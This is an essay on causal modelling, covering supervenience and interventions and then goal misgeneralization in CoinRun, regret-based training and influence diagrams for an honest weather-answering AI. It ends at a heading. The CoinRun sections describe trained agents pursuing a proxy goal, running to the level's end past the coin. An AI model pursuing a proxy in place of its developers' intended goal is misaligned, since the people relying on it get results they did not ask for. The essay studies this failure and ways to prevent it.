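The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up supervenience in the slogan that there cannot be a difference in one respect without a difference in the other. B supervenes on T because B cannot change unless T does. T does not supervene on B, since a room can warm from 15 to 25°F and stay below freezing. On Hoffmann-Kolss's definition for causal models, X supervenes on a set of variables if, whatever value X has, the variables in the set have values that together make that value necessary. The set is then a supervenience base of X. A base can have several members, as when total cholesterol supervenes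 on HDL and LDL together.

### A case that independent fixability misses

Some variables pass this test even though one is part of the other. Hoffmann-Kolss describes a headache study in which people may take an ineffective medicine (M = 1) and may drink a large glass of water (W = 1). A third variable, S, is 1 if M and W have the same value, meaning that the person either takes the medicine with water or does neither. Hoffmann-Kolss introduces S for another purpose, discussed below, but it also shows a limit of independent fixability.

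M and S satisfy independent fixability, because all four combinations of their values are possible. A person who takes the medicine has S = 1 with water and S = 0 without it, and for a person who doesn't take it, these values are reversed. Suppose that 80% of people drink the water whether or not they take the medicine. S is then 1 for 80% of those who take the medicine and 20% of those who don't. Assigning the medicine at random would give the same figures, so by the usual experimental standard the medicine has a large effect on S. But the medicine has no effect on anything, and S varies with it only because taking the medicine is part of how S is defined.

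Hoffmann-Kolss proposes that two variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect if and only if their minimal supervenience bases do not overlap. A minimal base is, roughly, one with no superfluous members. The natural base for S is M and W together, and the natural base for M is M itself, so neither S nor M can cause the other. T and B also fail the criterion, since both rest on the temperature. The temperature of the air and the state of the water in the pipes have separate bases, so the first can cause the second.

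The criterion also explains why neither of Spirtes's two sums, C and D, causes the other. Although one can set them to any pair of values, both depend on the same two particle positions.

The criterion's weak point is the word "natural". S and W together determine M. If the person drank water and the values of M and W match, the person took the medicine. Neither S nor W determines M alone, so formally they are a minimal base for M. Because W belongs to that base, the criterion would count taking a medicine and drinking water as overlapping, which is absurd. Hoffmann-Kolss therefore requires the variables in a minimal base to be comparatively natural, which excludes S.

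Hoffmann-Kolss shows how to get around a purely formal rule that bans bases containing logical or mathematical compounds of variables already in the model. Let X = A₁ + A₂ and Y = A₃ + A₄, where the four A's are unrelated and do not appear in the model. Then define Z₁ = A₁ + A₃ and Z₂ = A₂ + A₄. Neither is a compound of X and Y, but X = Z₁ + Z₂ − Y, so Y is again a necessary member of a base for X. Similar constructions would probably get around further bans.

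So the overlap criterion depends on a prior judgement about which quantities are basic. Nobody will dispute that judgement for temperature and freezing, but Spirtes's doubts about personality traits apply here too, because it is much less clear what the parts of a personality trait are.

### Whether a supervening variable can cause anything

People say that pipes froze because the room was below freezing, which suggests that B is a perfectly good cause of F. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that Woodward's account of causation rules this out. On that account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other relevant variables stay fixed. Baumgartner's own example is a mental state that supervenes on a physical state of the brain, but the argument runs in the same way for a room:

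1. If B causes F, there must be a possible intervention on B that changes F.
2. Such an intervention must be independent of every cause of F whose route to F bypasses B.
3. T causes F, and its route bypasses B, because T does not cause B.
4. Nothing can change B without changing T.
5. So there is no possible intervention on B with respect to F, and B does not cause F.

In effect, the base confounds every attempt to set the supervening variable. Leaving T out of the model makes no difference, because step 2 covers all causes of F, including any the model omits. Baumgartner doesn't believe the conclusion, and thinks scientists should investigate whether such variables have effects. He intends the argument to show that one of its premises must be rejected.

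Woodward drops the requirement to hold the base fixed. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he argues that arguments like Baumgartner's rest on a mistake about what researchers should control for. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he adds that an intervention on an upper-level variable simultaneously changes its lower-level realizer to match the new value, and that the realizer is not a confounder. Under the revised definition, the independence conditions apply to variables that are causally or correlationally related to X and Y, but not to those related by supervenience or definition.

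Hoffmann-Kolss illustrates the point with rainfall. A study of plant growth might include a variable for whether a region gets more than 70 millimetres of rain a month in summer. It would be pointless to ask researchers to change this variable while keeping the exact rainfall the same. Controlling for air pressure in the barometer example is different, because researchers can sensibly ask what happens when the needle moves and the pressure doesn't.

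A case in Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism*, further supports Woodward. Suppose researchers test whether a person's headache causes a rash by giving the person an effective painkiller and watching the rash. The person is also allergic to apples. Let Q = 1 if the person eats apples or does not take the painkiller. Q can affect the rash, since one way to change Q from 0 to 1 is to feed the person apples. Q is also correlated with the painkiller, because taking the painkiller is part of Q's definition. If that correlation counted against the experiment, the painkiller would not be a proper intervention on the headache, and neither would any other treatment, because one can define a similar Q for each.

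Holding Q fixed can make a rash look like an effect of curing a headache. A person who has taken no painkiller and eaten no apples has Q = 1. To give the painkiller and keep Q at 1, the researchers would have to feed the person apples, and a rash would follow. Hoffmann-Kolss would exclude variables such as Q because they lump together very different causal powers.

Woodward's exemption needs a limit, however, because if researchers may ignore any variable that belongs to some base of X, they may ignore nearly every variable. Hoffmann-Kolss introduced S to show this. S and W form a base for M, and W is a non-redundant member of it, so a study of whether the medicine cures headaches would no longer have to control for water. But water can relieve a headache caused by dehydration, and people often take medicine with water, so W is a confounder that the study should control for. Hoffmann-Kolss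 suggests that the solution may again be to require bases made of variables that are natural or fundamental enough. Woodward's reply and the overlap criterion would then both depend on a judgement about which variables qualify.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) argue in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* that insisting on independent fixability and never putting T and B in the same model also fails to solve the problem. Suppose B causes F in a model that leaves out T. Replacing B with T gives an equally acceptable model in which T causes F. Whatever sets B causes B in one model, so after the same replacement it causes T in another. It therefore reaches F through T as well as through B, and it can never change B without changing T. That violates the definition of an intervention on B, even though no model contained both variables. Unlike older arguments against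 mental causation, this one doesn't assume that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya avoid the conclusion by weakening supervenience. They require only that a difference in the mental state change the probability of at least one physical state. In their example, four physical states p₁ to p₄ are equally likely. A mental state m₁ accompanies them with probabilities 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the alternative, m₂, occurs the rest of the time. Since p₂ is compatible with both, an intervention could change m₁ to m₂ and leave the brain in p₂, so the physical state need not confound the intervention. But if the mental state then changes something physical, the physical world is not causally closed. Keeping it closed means allowing mental states to cause only other mental states.

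This way of avoiding the problem may work for minds, but it doesn't work for freezing. A room at 15°F is below freezing with probability 1, and no discovery could change that. The same is true of any variable computed from another, such as a record of whether an agent met a goal in a game. For such variables, we have to choose between Baumgartner's conclusion and something like Woodward's reply.

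Woodward's reply seems better, because Baumgartner's rule would disqualify far too many causes. Fixing any two of HDL, LDL and total cholesterol fixes the third, so under the rule none of them could cause heart disease. Gebharter and Sekatskaya report a later objection from Baumgartner that if an intervention changes the base along with the supervening variable, nobody can tell which of them causes the effect. For freezing, researchers can compare rooms at 15 and 25°F, both below freezing. If the pipes froze equally often in both, they would need to know only B, not T. In the invented example the rates are 80% and 20%, so the exact temperature matters and B is a crude summary of it. This comparison seems to leave no further question about which variable causes the pipes to freeze.

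### Putting the definition in the model

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) offers a formal way to keep both variables. It adds constraints to the rules of an ordinary causal model, which are called equations. The constraints specify which combinations of values can occur together. Some variables may have no equation. After an intervention, one looks for states that satisfy both the equations and the constraints.

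In one of their examples, one researcher measures temperature in Celsius (TC) and another in Fahrenheit (TF), and both study heatstroke. The combined model has these rules:

- TC := U, where U stands for the weather
- heatstroke := 1 if TC is at least 40, and 0 otherwise
- constraint: TF = 1.8·TC + 32

Suppose U is 35, so TC is 35, TF is 95 and there is no heatstroke. If TC is set to 40, the constraint makes TF 104 and the patient gets heatstroke, as expected. But if TF is set to 104, no state satisfies all the requirements, because the equation for TC still keeps it at 35 and the constraint does not allow 35°C together with 104°F. Any statement about what would happen is then vacuously true, including both "the patient would get heatstroke" and "the patient would not".

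The solution is an operation called disconnection, written disc(TC), which removes the equation for TC so that only the constraints restrict its value. After disc(TC) and TF ← 104, where the arrow means "is set to", the only state left has TC = 40 and heatstroke. Disconnection is a formal counterpart of Woodward's reply, and Beckers and colleagues describe their framework as formalising suggestions he made. Baumgartner's argument works because it keeps the base fixed while someone tries to change the supervening variable, whereas disconnection lets the base change too.

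For the room with pipes, T keeps its equation, B has none, and the constraint is that B = 1 exactly when T is below 32°F. Suppose the room is at 15°F. Setting B to 0 without disconnecting T has no solution. If T is disconnected, setting B to 0 leaves two solutions, 40 and 50°F, and the pipes are safe in both. Setting B to 1 also leaves two, 15 and 25°F, and the risk to the pipes differs greatly between them. Beckers and colleagues follow Spirtes and Scheines in calling an intervention of this kind ambiguous.

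One of their axioms makes the meaning of such an intervention exact. Let φ be any claim about the outcome, such as "the pipes do not freeze". Then

[disc(T), B ← b] φ if and only if [T ← t, B ← b] φ for every value t of T

The combinations that the constraint forbids have no solutions, so they satisfy φ vacuously, and the remaining claim is about every temperature compatible with B = b. In this framework, an intervention on B is therefore shorthand for a family of interventions on T. Saying that setting B to 0 would protect the pipes means that setting T to any value at or above freezing would protect them.

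When there are more variables, a modeller also has to state which of them may change. Beckers and colleagues describe a point on a plane by its coordinates X and Y, its distance R from the origin and its angle θ. Suppose the point starts at (3, 4), so that R = 5, and X is then set to 4. Disconnecting R and θ, which lets them change, keeps Y fixed and moves the point to (4, 4). Disconnecting Y and R keeps the angle fixed and moves the point to about (4, 5.33). Disconnecting Y and θ keeps the distance fixed and moves the point to (4, 3). "do(X = 4)" doesn't distinguish between these three actions. If X were set to 6 instead, the third would be impossible, because no point 5 units from the origin has X = 6.

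The framework lets researchers combine models that use different units or different summaries, and it keeps them from mistaking a definition for a causal arrow. They can also combine a detailed model with a coarse one by treating the function that converts one into the other as a constraint. But the modeller still has to decide which variables to disconnect. The framework also doesn't improve a crude variable such as B, which remains a poor guide to how often the pipes freeze, though the model makes this visible. Beckers and colleagues would like a more systematic account of which interventions are meaningful.

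### A shared part is not a common cause

In Stern and Eva's example of a common cause, daily sales of ice cream and suntan lotion are correlated because hot weather raises both. Two averages can also be correlated because they share a part. If a room's temperature varies independently from day to day, with the same variance each day, then its average over Monday and Tuesday and its average over Tuesday and Wednesday have a correlation of 0.5 across many weeks. As with Spirtes's sums, neither average causes the other, and Tuesday's temperature is a part of both rather than a cause of either.

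The two cases can look the same statistically. Among days with the same weather, sales of ice cream and lotion may be unrelated, and among weeks with the same Tuesday temperature, X and Y are unrelated too. Stern and Eva note this parallel between causes and supervenience bases. In their example, a surface's colour and electrical conductivity both supervene on its subatomic structure, so the two are independent once one specifies the structure precisely enough. An analyst with only a table of correlations cannot tell whether a third variable is a cause of the other two or a component of them.

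The difference appears when someone intervenes. A shop can give away suntan lotion in any way that doesn't affect ice cream by some other route, and ice cream sales will stay the same, so lotion has a definite effect on ice cream sales, which is zero. The effect of raising X by 1 degree depends on how it is done. Heating the room by 2 degrees on Monday raises X by 1 degree and doesn't change Y. Heating it by 2 degrees on Tuesday raises both X and Y by 1 degree. In past data, each extra degree of X goes with half a degree more of Y, which matches neither result. X has no single effect on Y for a confounder to distort, so this mismatch is not confounding, although it looks like it.

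Researchers can deal with a common cause by randomising, which cuts the link between the cause and the variable they set, but this does not remove a shared part, because that part belongs to the variable's definition. Researchers can only work with the parts that the two variables don't share, as in heating the room on Monday, and sometimes there are none. If X and Y were both the average temperature for Monday and Tuesday, recorded in different units, no action on the room could change one without changing the other.

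## CoinRun: reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level

The coin experiment took place in CoinRun, a simple video game for testing learning agents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the experiment to explain goal misgeneralization. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are two goals scored on the same run, so their scores share a component, much as two averages can both include Tuesday's temperature. But the coin and the wall at the end of the level are separate objects, and someone can move either one without moving the other. Whether "confounded" has a definite meaning here depends on whether it refers to the objects, the two scores or the rules that produce the scores.

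### The game and the experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a number called a seed. The agent starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles between them kill the agent on contact. The agent earns reward only by collecting the coin. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

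*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) is an early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues. It describes an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested in levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

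Koch and colleagues also trained agents with a randomly placed coin in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The larger this share, the less often the agents ran to the end and missed the coin. A page of recordings from the experiment, *coinrun videos*, describes another variant, in which the coin was always somewhere in the last 20% of the level during training. That agent learned to get the coin wherever the researchers put it.

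Counting coins can hide the failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained their own agent on ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid dying. When they watched it play, it ran past coins.

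The agent may not have learned exactly "reach the end" either. It was trained with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. When Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, its estimates were much higher near the end wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. They then had the agent play levels where it could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor passed through and kept moving right in all 114 runs that reached it. The actor's behaviour therefore fits "move right" better than "reach the wall", which is the goal that fits the critic's estimates. In ordinary levels, these goals and the intended one all lead to the same place.

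### What it means to finish a level

"Finish the level" could mean either goal, so it matters how the game defines finishing. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, which includes a revised CoinRun, describes the goal as collecting the coin at the far right. It records whether the player completed the level, and its instructions use "reach the end of a level" for the event that ends a run and starts the next level. When the coin is at the far right, all these phrases refer to the same event.

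Once the coin moves, an agent can reach the far right of the level without reaching the coin. It still has to collect the coin to finish the level, and nothing happens when it reaches the far right. According to *coinrun videos*, an agent that gets there without the coin stays in the level until time runs out and earns nothing. Armstrong and colleagues show one jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Given what the game counts as finishing, it would therefore be wrong to say that the agent learned to finish the level instead of getting the coin. "End reached" has to mean that the agent got to the far right, whether or not the level was over.

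Because collecting the coin ends the level, an agent that touches a coin placed halfway along can't go on to reach the end. To achieve both, it has to get past the coin, reach the end and come back. An agent that maximised "end reached" would therefore jump over any coin in its way, but the trained agent sometimes runs into coins by accident. In training, it never met a coin that could stop it short of the end, so it had no chance to learn to avoid one.

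### The confounding account

On the confounding account, goal misgeneralization is a form of causal confusion, in which a learner misidentifies what causes what. In training, something that doesn't cause the reward always accompanies the thing that does, and the learner settles on the wrong one if it is easier to learn. In CoinRun, touching the coin causes the reward, but the agent is always at the far right when it touches the coin in training. On this account, misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. The account correctly predicts that moving the coin in some training levels will help. It also suggests running experiments to find the true cause and describing the task in more detail, perhaps in ordinary language.

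The idea of causal confusion comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which studies systems that learn by copying an expert. Its main example is a driving network that sees a brake light on the dashboard and learns to brake only when the light is on. This network predicts the expert's actions well in training but drives badly, while a network trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden drives well.

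De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in several simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the learner's input. In Pong, the learner with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse. They also cite another team's driving experiment, in which networks given the car's recent path averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for networks without it.

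Their causal model is conventional. Its variables are features of the current state and the expert's current action, and the confounder is the previous state and action, which influence the features. To correct a learner, they train one network that can act on any chosen subset of the features. They then find the right subset either by asking the expert about states where the candidate subsets lead to different actions, or by running the network on candidate subsets and comparing the rewards.

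No variable in this model is a goal. People who extend the account to goals sometimes call the proxy the confounding variable, which is the same mistake as calling the brake light the confounding variable. A more important question is whether reaching the end of a level is related to the reward in the same way that the brake light is related to the expert's braking.

In the training levels, steering an agent to the end does earn the reward, because the coin is there, whereas switching on the light wouldn't make the expert brake. But moving the end wall to wherever the agent is, while leaving the coin in place, also makes "end reached" true and earns nothing. The effect of "end reached" on the reward therefore depends on how it is made true, and calling their correlation spurious is right only when the wall is moved.

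### A causal model of the game

A causal model of CoinRun needs a variable for the level's length and one for each position. It also needs the agent's path, meaning everything the agent does in the level. Let K = 1 if the agent collects the coin and E = 1 if it reaches the end. In training, the rules are roughly these:

- length := whatever the level generator produces from the seed
- end position := length
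- coin position := length
- path := the agent's moves, which depend on the obstacles and on what the agent sees of the coin and the end
- K := 1 if the path touches the coin position, and 0 otherwise
- E := 1 if the path touches the end position, and 0 otherwise
- reward := a fixed positive amount if K = 1, and 0 otherwise

Arrows run from length to the two positions, and from the positions to the path. K and E are success variables, so their rules are definitions rather than causal arrows. Moving the coin replaces the third rule and leaves the others unchanged.

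Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent dies or gets stuck in 10% of levels. It plays 1,000 levels with the coin at the end, then another 1,000, 20 of which (2%) have the coin somewhere else. In those 20 levels, an agent that heads for the end runs into the coin 10 times, misses it and reaches the end 8 times, and fails twice. An agent that heads for the coin gets it 18 times and fails twice.

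| Outcome | Coin at the end in all levels | Coin moved in 20 levels, agent heads for the end | Coin moved in 20 levels, agent heads for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and end (K = 1, E = 1) | 900 | 882 | 882 |
| Coin only (K = 1, E = 0) | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| End only (K = 0, E = 1) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither (K = 0, E = 0) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first column, K and E are equal in every run, and the two agents would produce identical results. After the move, the correlation between K and E falls only from 1 to about 0.91, whichever agent is playing. The important change is that the agent that heads for the end now misses 8 rewards that the other agent gets.

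### The two positions

The coin position and the end position can be confounded in the textbook sense. The level's length is a common cause of both, and neither affects the other. Suppose half of the levels are 50 tiles long and half are 80. In training, a coin at tile 50 means that the level ends at tile 50. If someone instead puts the coin at tile 50 in every level, only half of the levels end there:

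P(end = 50 | coin = 50) = 1

P(end = 50 | do(coin = 50)) = 0.5

The positions also pass the test of independent fixability, because one can set either to any value regardless of the other. No definition rules out a coin at tile 80 of a 50-tile level, since a level can continue beyond its end wall, as it did in the experiment where the agent walked through the wall.

The claim that "the proxy was confounded with the goal" is definite, and true of ordinary CoinRun, if it means that the length of the level determined where both the coin and the end were. It is less clear that this confounding explains the failure. In the variant with the coin in the last 20% of the level, length is still a common cause of the two positions, because longer levels have coins farther to the right. The positions are still strongly associated, yet that agent learned to get the coin. When the coin is moved in only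 a few percent of levels, the positions are also still confounded, and the agent again learned to get the coin. Confounded positions are therefore evidently not sufficient for the failure.

They do not seem necessary either. In one of the maze environments described below, every maze has the same grid size, and training can place a piece of cheese in the top left corner of every one. The positions of the cheese and the corner then never change, so there is no correlation between them for a common cause to explain. Agents still learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese when it is placed elsewhere. The failure requires that going to one place always, or nearly always, does as well in training as going to the other. A common cause can bring this about, but so can keeping both positions fixed.

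### The two records of success

Confounding between K and E is harder to make sense of. Both depend on the path, but the path is part of each of them rather than a common cause. K and E therefore overlap, as total cholesterol overlaps with HDL, and neither can cause the other. This would be true even if every coin position were random.

Randomising the coin's position cuts its link to the length of the level, which removes the confounding between the positions. If confounding also produced the correlation between K and E, that correlation should disappear. Suppose the agent that heads for the end plays 1,000 levels, each with a moved coin, and has the same success rates as before. It gets only the coin in 500 levels, reaches only the end in 400, and does neither in 100. K and E are still correlated, now at about −0.82, because touching the coin ends the level and so prevents the agent from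 reaching the end.

If touching the coin did not end the level, the agent would reach the end in 900 of these levels and collect the coin on the way in 500 of them. The correlation would then be about +0.33, because a run that ends early in a pit tends to miss both the coin and the end. In each case the coin's position is random, and the correlation comes from how the game scores a path and when it stops a run. There is no confounder, though an analyst who saw only the records might look for one.

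Perhaps the agent is the common cause. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a real case of this, called policy confounding (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). An agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze, and the signal shows which of two goals at the far end gives the reward. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, so it can use its location to choose a goal without remembering the signal. When patches of ice make it slip from one path to the other, it can no longer choose correctly. The agent's policy created the correlation between location and correct goal, and random movement would have removed it.

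Changing the policy has no such effect in the CoinRun training levels. The coin is at the end, so K equals E whether the agent runs, wanders or stands still. Policy confounding therefore can't explain why K equals E in training, though once the coin moves, the agent's policy does affect how often they agree. Suau and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Langosco and colleagues by saying that the latter deliberately introduced features that correlate with the agent's objective. That is true of a maze in which Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. In CoinRun, however, the coin was already at the far right, and they changed only its position in the test.

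The maze with the coloured signal also illustrates a definite claim of this kind within a single run. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) defines policy confounding with the do-operator. Its example is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other, where the door gives a reward only if the agent has the key. Under the best policy, an agent next to the door always has the key, but an agent that someone places there may not. Location can be set directly, so the difference between observing it and setting it has a definite size. Neither K nor E can be set directly, because setting either of them requires setting a path, a position or both.

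### The two reward functions

The third sense of "goal" is a rule for assigning reward. Armstrong and colleagues write R for the rule that gives a reward of 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ for the rule that gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right end of the level. They note that R = R′ on the training levels, meaning both rules give the same scores there. The rules don't vary from run to run, so nothing in a set of training runs could confound them.

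It is more useful to ask how a level relates to two rules. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines goals as reward functions and classifies levels by whether they distinguish between two goals. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. These definitions don't require a common cause or a correlation, so they apply even to a single level, where a correlation would be meaningless. Friedl and colleagues call a whole training environment ambiguous between two goals when the same policies are best for both.

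Rare distinguishing levels may not be enough to keep training from producing a policy that pursues the proxy. Suppose rewards in a level lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere scores at most 1 below the best policy in each of those levels and matches it elsewhere, so its average score is at most α below the best. If training stops within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at that policy. In the invented example, α is 0.02, and the agent that heads for the end earns 0.892 per level, while the one that heads for the coin earns 0.900. A training process that can't detect a difference of 0.008 can't use the scores to select the second agent over the first.

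Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose choosing levels by regret, which is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one in a given level θ:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V(π, θ) is the average reward that policy π earns in θ. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and training then tries to reduce it. For the agent that heads for the end, these are the levels where it misses the coin. In the 20 levels with a moved coin, it gets 10 rewards to the other agent's 18, a difference of 0.4 per level instead of 0.008. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable falls short by at most ε on the true goal in any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the adversary can find the relevant levels, and that the reward in them is correct.

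The experiments used three grid mazes rather than CoinRun. In the first, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. In the second, the proxy is to reach a dish that usually holds the cheese. In the third, the reward is for opening chests with keys, and the proxy is to collect keys whether or not they are useful. The share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

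Ordinary training, which samples levels at random, failed in the corner maze and the key maze until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%. The most advanced one, which stored high-regret levels and made small edits to them, was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. But this version was given the exact maximum reward for each level, which researchers seldom know. When it had to estimate that reward from past runs, it did worse than ordinary training in the key maze, because agents rarely found the best strategy and the estimates were biased.

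Most of these methods could do little if training contained no distinguishing levels, because an adversary that can only replay or slightly alter old levels never finds one. The editing method could still succeed when the researchers allowed edits that separated the cheese from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that moving the coin in 2% of levels prevented the failure in CoinRun, and that Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero. The different thresholds probably have several causes, and there is no reason to expect one figure to work for every game.

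### Putting the coin on the agent

"Coin collected" looks like a better variable than "end reached" in one respect, because the agent earns the same reward no matter how we make it true. But different ways of making it true may teach the agent different things, as with the order of the coloured spheres. The argument that follows is an inference from the test for ambiguous manipulation, not an experimental result.

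There are at least two ways to make K equal 1. An experimenter can leave the coin where it is and let the agent walk to it, or can drop the coin onto the agent wherever the agent is. The choice matters because of the kind of training that Koch and colleagues used, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the agent would normally get from the same situation. This extra reward is called the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected reward after taking action a in situation s, and V is the expected reward averaged over the actions the agent might take there. Suau mentions earlier work that interprets the advantage as a measure of an action's causal effect on the total reward.

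Suppose the agent is one step from the end of its time and goes left or right with equal probability:

1. The coin is one step to the right. Going right earns 1 and going left earns 0, so the average is 0.5. The advantage of going right is +0.5 and that of going left is −0.5. Training makes the agent more likely to go right.
2. The experimenter drops the coin onto the agent whichever way it goes. Both actions earn 1, and the average is 1. Both advantages are 0, so training has no reason to favour either action.

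If the agent goes right, K is 1 and the reward is 1 in both cases. In the first case the agent learns to approach the coin, but in the second it learns nothing about where to go. (In practice it might briefly learn something worse, because until the critic learns to predict the gift, training reinforces whatever the agent was doing when the coin landed.) So do(K = 1) has a definite effect on the reward but not on the agent's later behaviour. By Dong's criterion, it is a well-defined intervention for studying the reward but not for studying that behaviour.

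A defender of the confounding account has a good reply. The only intervention the account needs is moving the coin, so nobody has to set K. Moving the coin is a definite change, Koch and colleagues made it, and agents trained with enough moved coins stopped ignoring them. Similarly, there are odd ways of producing a storm, but nobody treats that as an objection to the claim that a barometer and a storm are confounded.

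This reply seems right about CoinRun, as long as the defender accepts that the confounded variables are the positions of a coin and a wall, and that "the goal was confounded with the proxy" is shorthand for that. The defender also has to say where the coin goes, because "move the coin" covers changes that probably have quite different effects on learning. Running right is still rewarded if the coin is in the middle of the agent's usual route, as it is when the coin is at the end, but not if the coin is on a ledge above the route.

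Even with the position specified, confounding can't explain which of the two goals the agent learns, because the coin's position and the end's position are equally confounded with each other. Koch and colleagues attribute the choice to the learner's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. They suspect that the agent learned to run right in CoinRun because that is such a simple pattern of action. To test a case without that advantage, they trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. Colour and shape had always occurred together in training, so their correlation can't explain why the agent followed colour.

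The reply also depends on each goal having its own object in the level. The coin and the wall are easy to separate because someone can move one without moving the other.

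## A weather-reporting AI: the goal as a utility node

In CoinRun, the coin is an object in the environment that stands for the goal, but many goals have no such object. Causal influence diagrams, which researchers use to model an agent's choices, give the goal its own node. This seems to solve the problem, but whether the node helps depends on what it would mean to set it. Friedl and colleagues use these diagrams to study honesty in AI systems, and their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather.

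### Chance, decision and utility

A causal influence diagram is a causal model with three kinds of node. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, describe the environment. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, stand for the agent's choices. The model has no fixed rule for a decision node because the agent's policy supplies one. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, hold the score that training tries to maximise. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

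The weather reporter receives a question (Q) and a report with measurements of temperature (M₁), rainfall (M₂) and wind speed (M₃). Its decision (D) is its answer. If the question is about a measurement, the utility (U) is 1 when the answer matches that measurement and 0 otherwise. Arrows therefore run from Q, D and the measurements to U. Dashed arrows from Q and the measurements to D show what the reporter can see.

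Sunshine, Y, is another chance node. It influences the measurements, but no arrow runs from it to D or U, because neither the agent nor the developers can see it. The agent has to infer it from the report, and the developers can't base the score on it. They would still like honest answers to questions about sunshine, and Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most likely to be true. So even here, the utility node scores only the answers the developers can check, and no node in the diagram represents the honesty about everything that they actually want.

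### What setting the node would mean

Take a single question, whether it is windy. Suppose that the developers check the answers against a second weather station, so that U is 1 if the answer matches the actual wind, W. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 70% of days are windy, and that the wind gauge behind the agent's report is always right during training. If we ignore the other measurements, someone could change this model in three ways:

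- **Set the score.** Under do(U = 1), the agent earns 1 whatever it answers.
- **Change a chance variable.** The wind gauge jams and shows "calm" every day.
- **Change the scoring function.** The developers replace U with a function U′, which rewards answers that match the report and ignores the actual wind.

The expected scores of two simple policies show how different these are:

| Change | Repeat the report | Always answer "windy" |
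|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.7 |
| do(U = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The gauge jams | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| U′ replaces U | 1 | 0.7 |
| The gauge jams and U′ replaces U | 1 | 0 |

Setting the score to 1 makes every policy equally good, much as dropping the coin onto the agent did. People who say that a goal was confounded with a proxy don't mean this kind of intervention.

When the gauge jams, the best policy changes but the goal doesn't. Friedl and colleagues use a similar case to explain a "robustly capable agent", which has an optimal policy for every change in the environment. Once such an agent learns that the gauge has jammed, it stops repeating the report and relies on the other measurements or on how often it is windy in general. Their other shifts work the same way. If the weather reports come from a hotter country, for example, the mean temperature might be 20°C instead of 10°C.

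Replacing U with U′ changes the goal, but the scores stay the same until the gauge jams. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) call a change in the environment a domain shift and a change in the objective a task shift. Their theorems cover only domain shifts on chance variables, which excludes task shifts and any other intervention on the utility or the decision.

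The notation makes these operations easy to mix up. In Friedl and colleagues' general definition, an intervention replaces the rules for any chosen variables with new ones. Formally, this covers all three cases, since do(U = 1) replaces the scoring function with a constant.

U is also ambiguous. If U is a number that a scoring program writes to memory, its arrows are causal, and it is independently fixable because someone could edit it without changing the answer or the weather. If U means "the answer is correct", it is a success variable and is not independently fixable, because nobody can set it to 1 when the answer is "windy" and the day is calm. The diagram looks the same in both cases, so drawing a node for the goal doesn't make the goal something one can set.

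### A node for the scoring function

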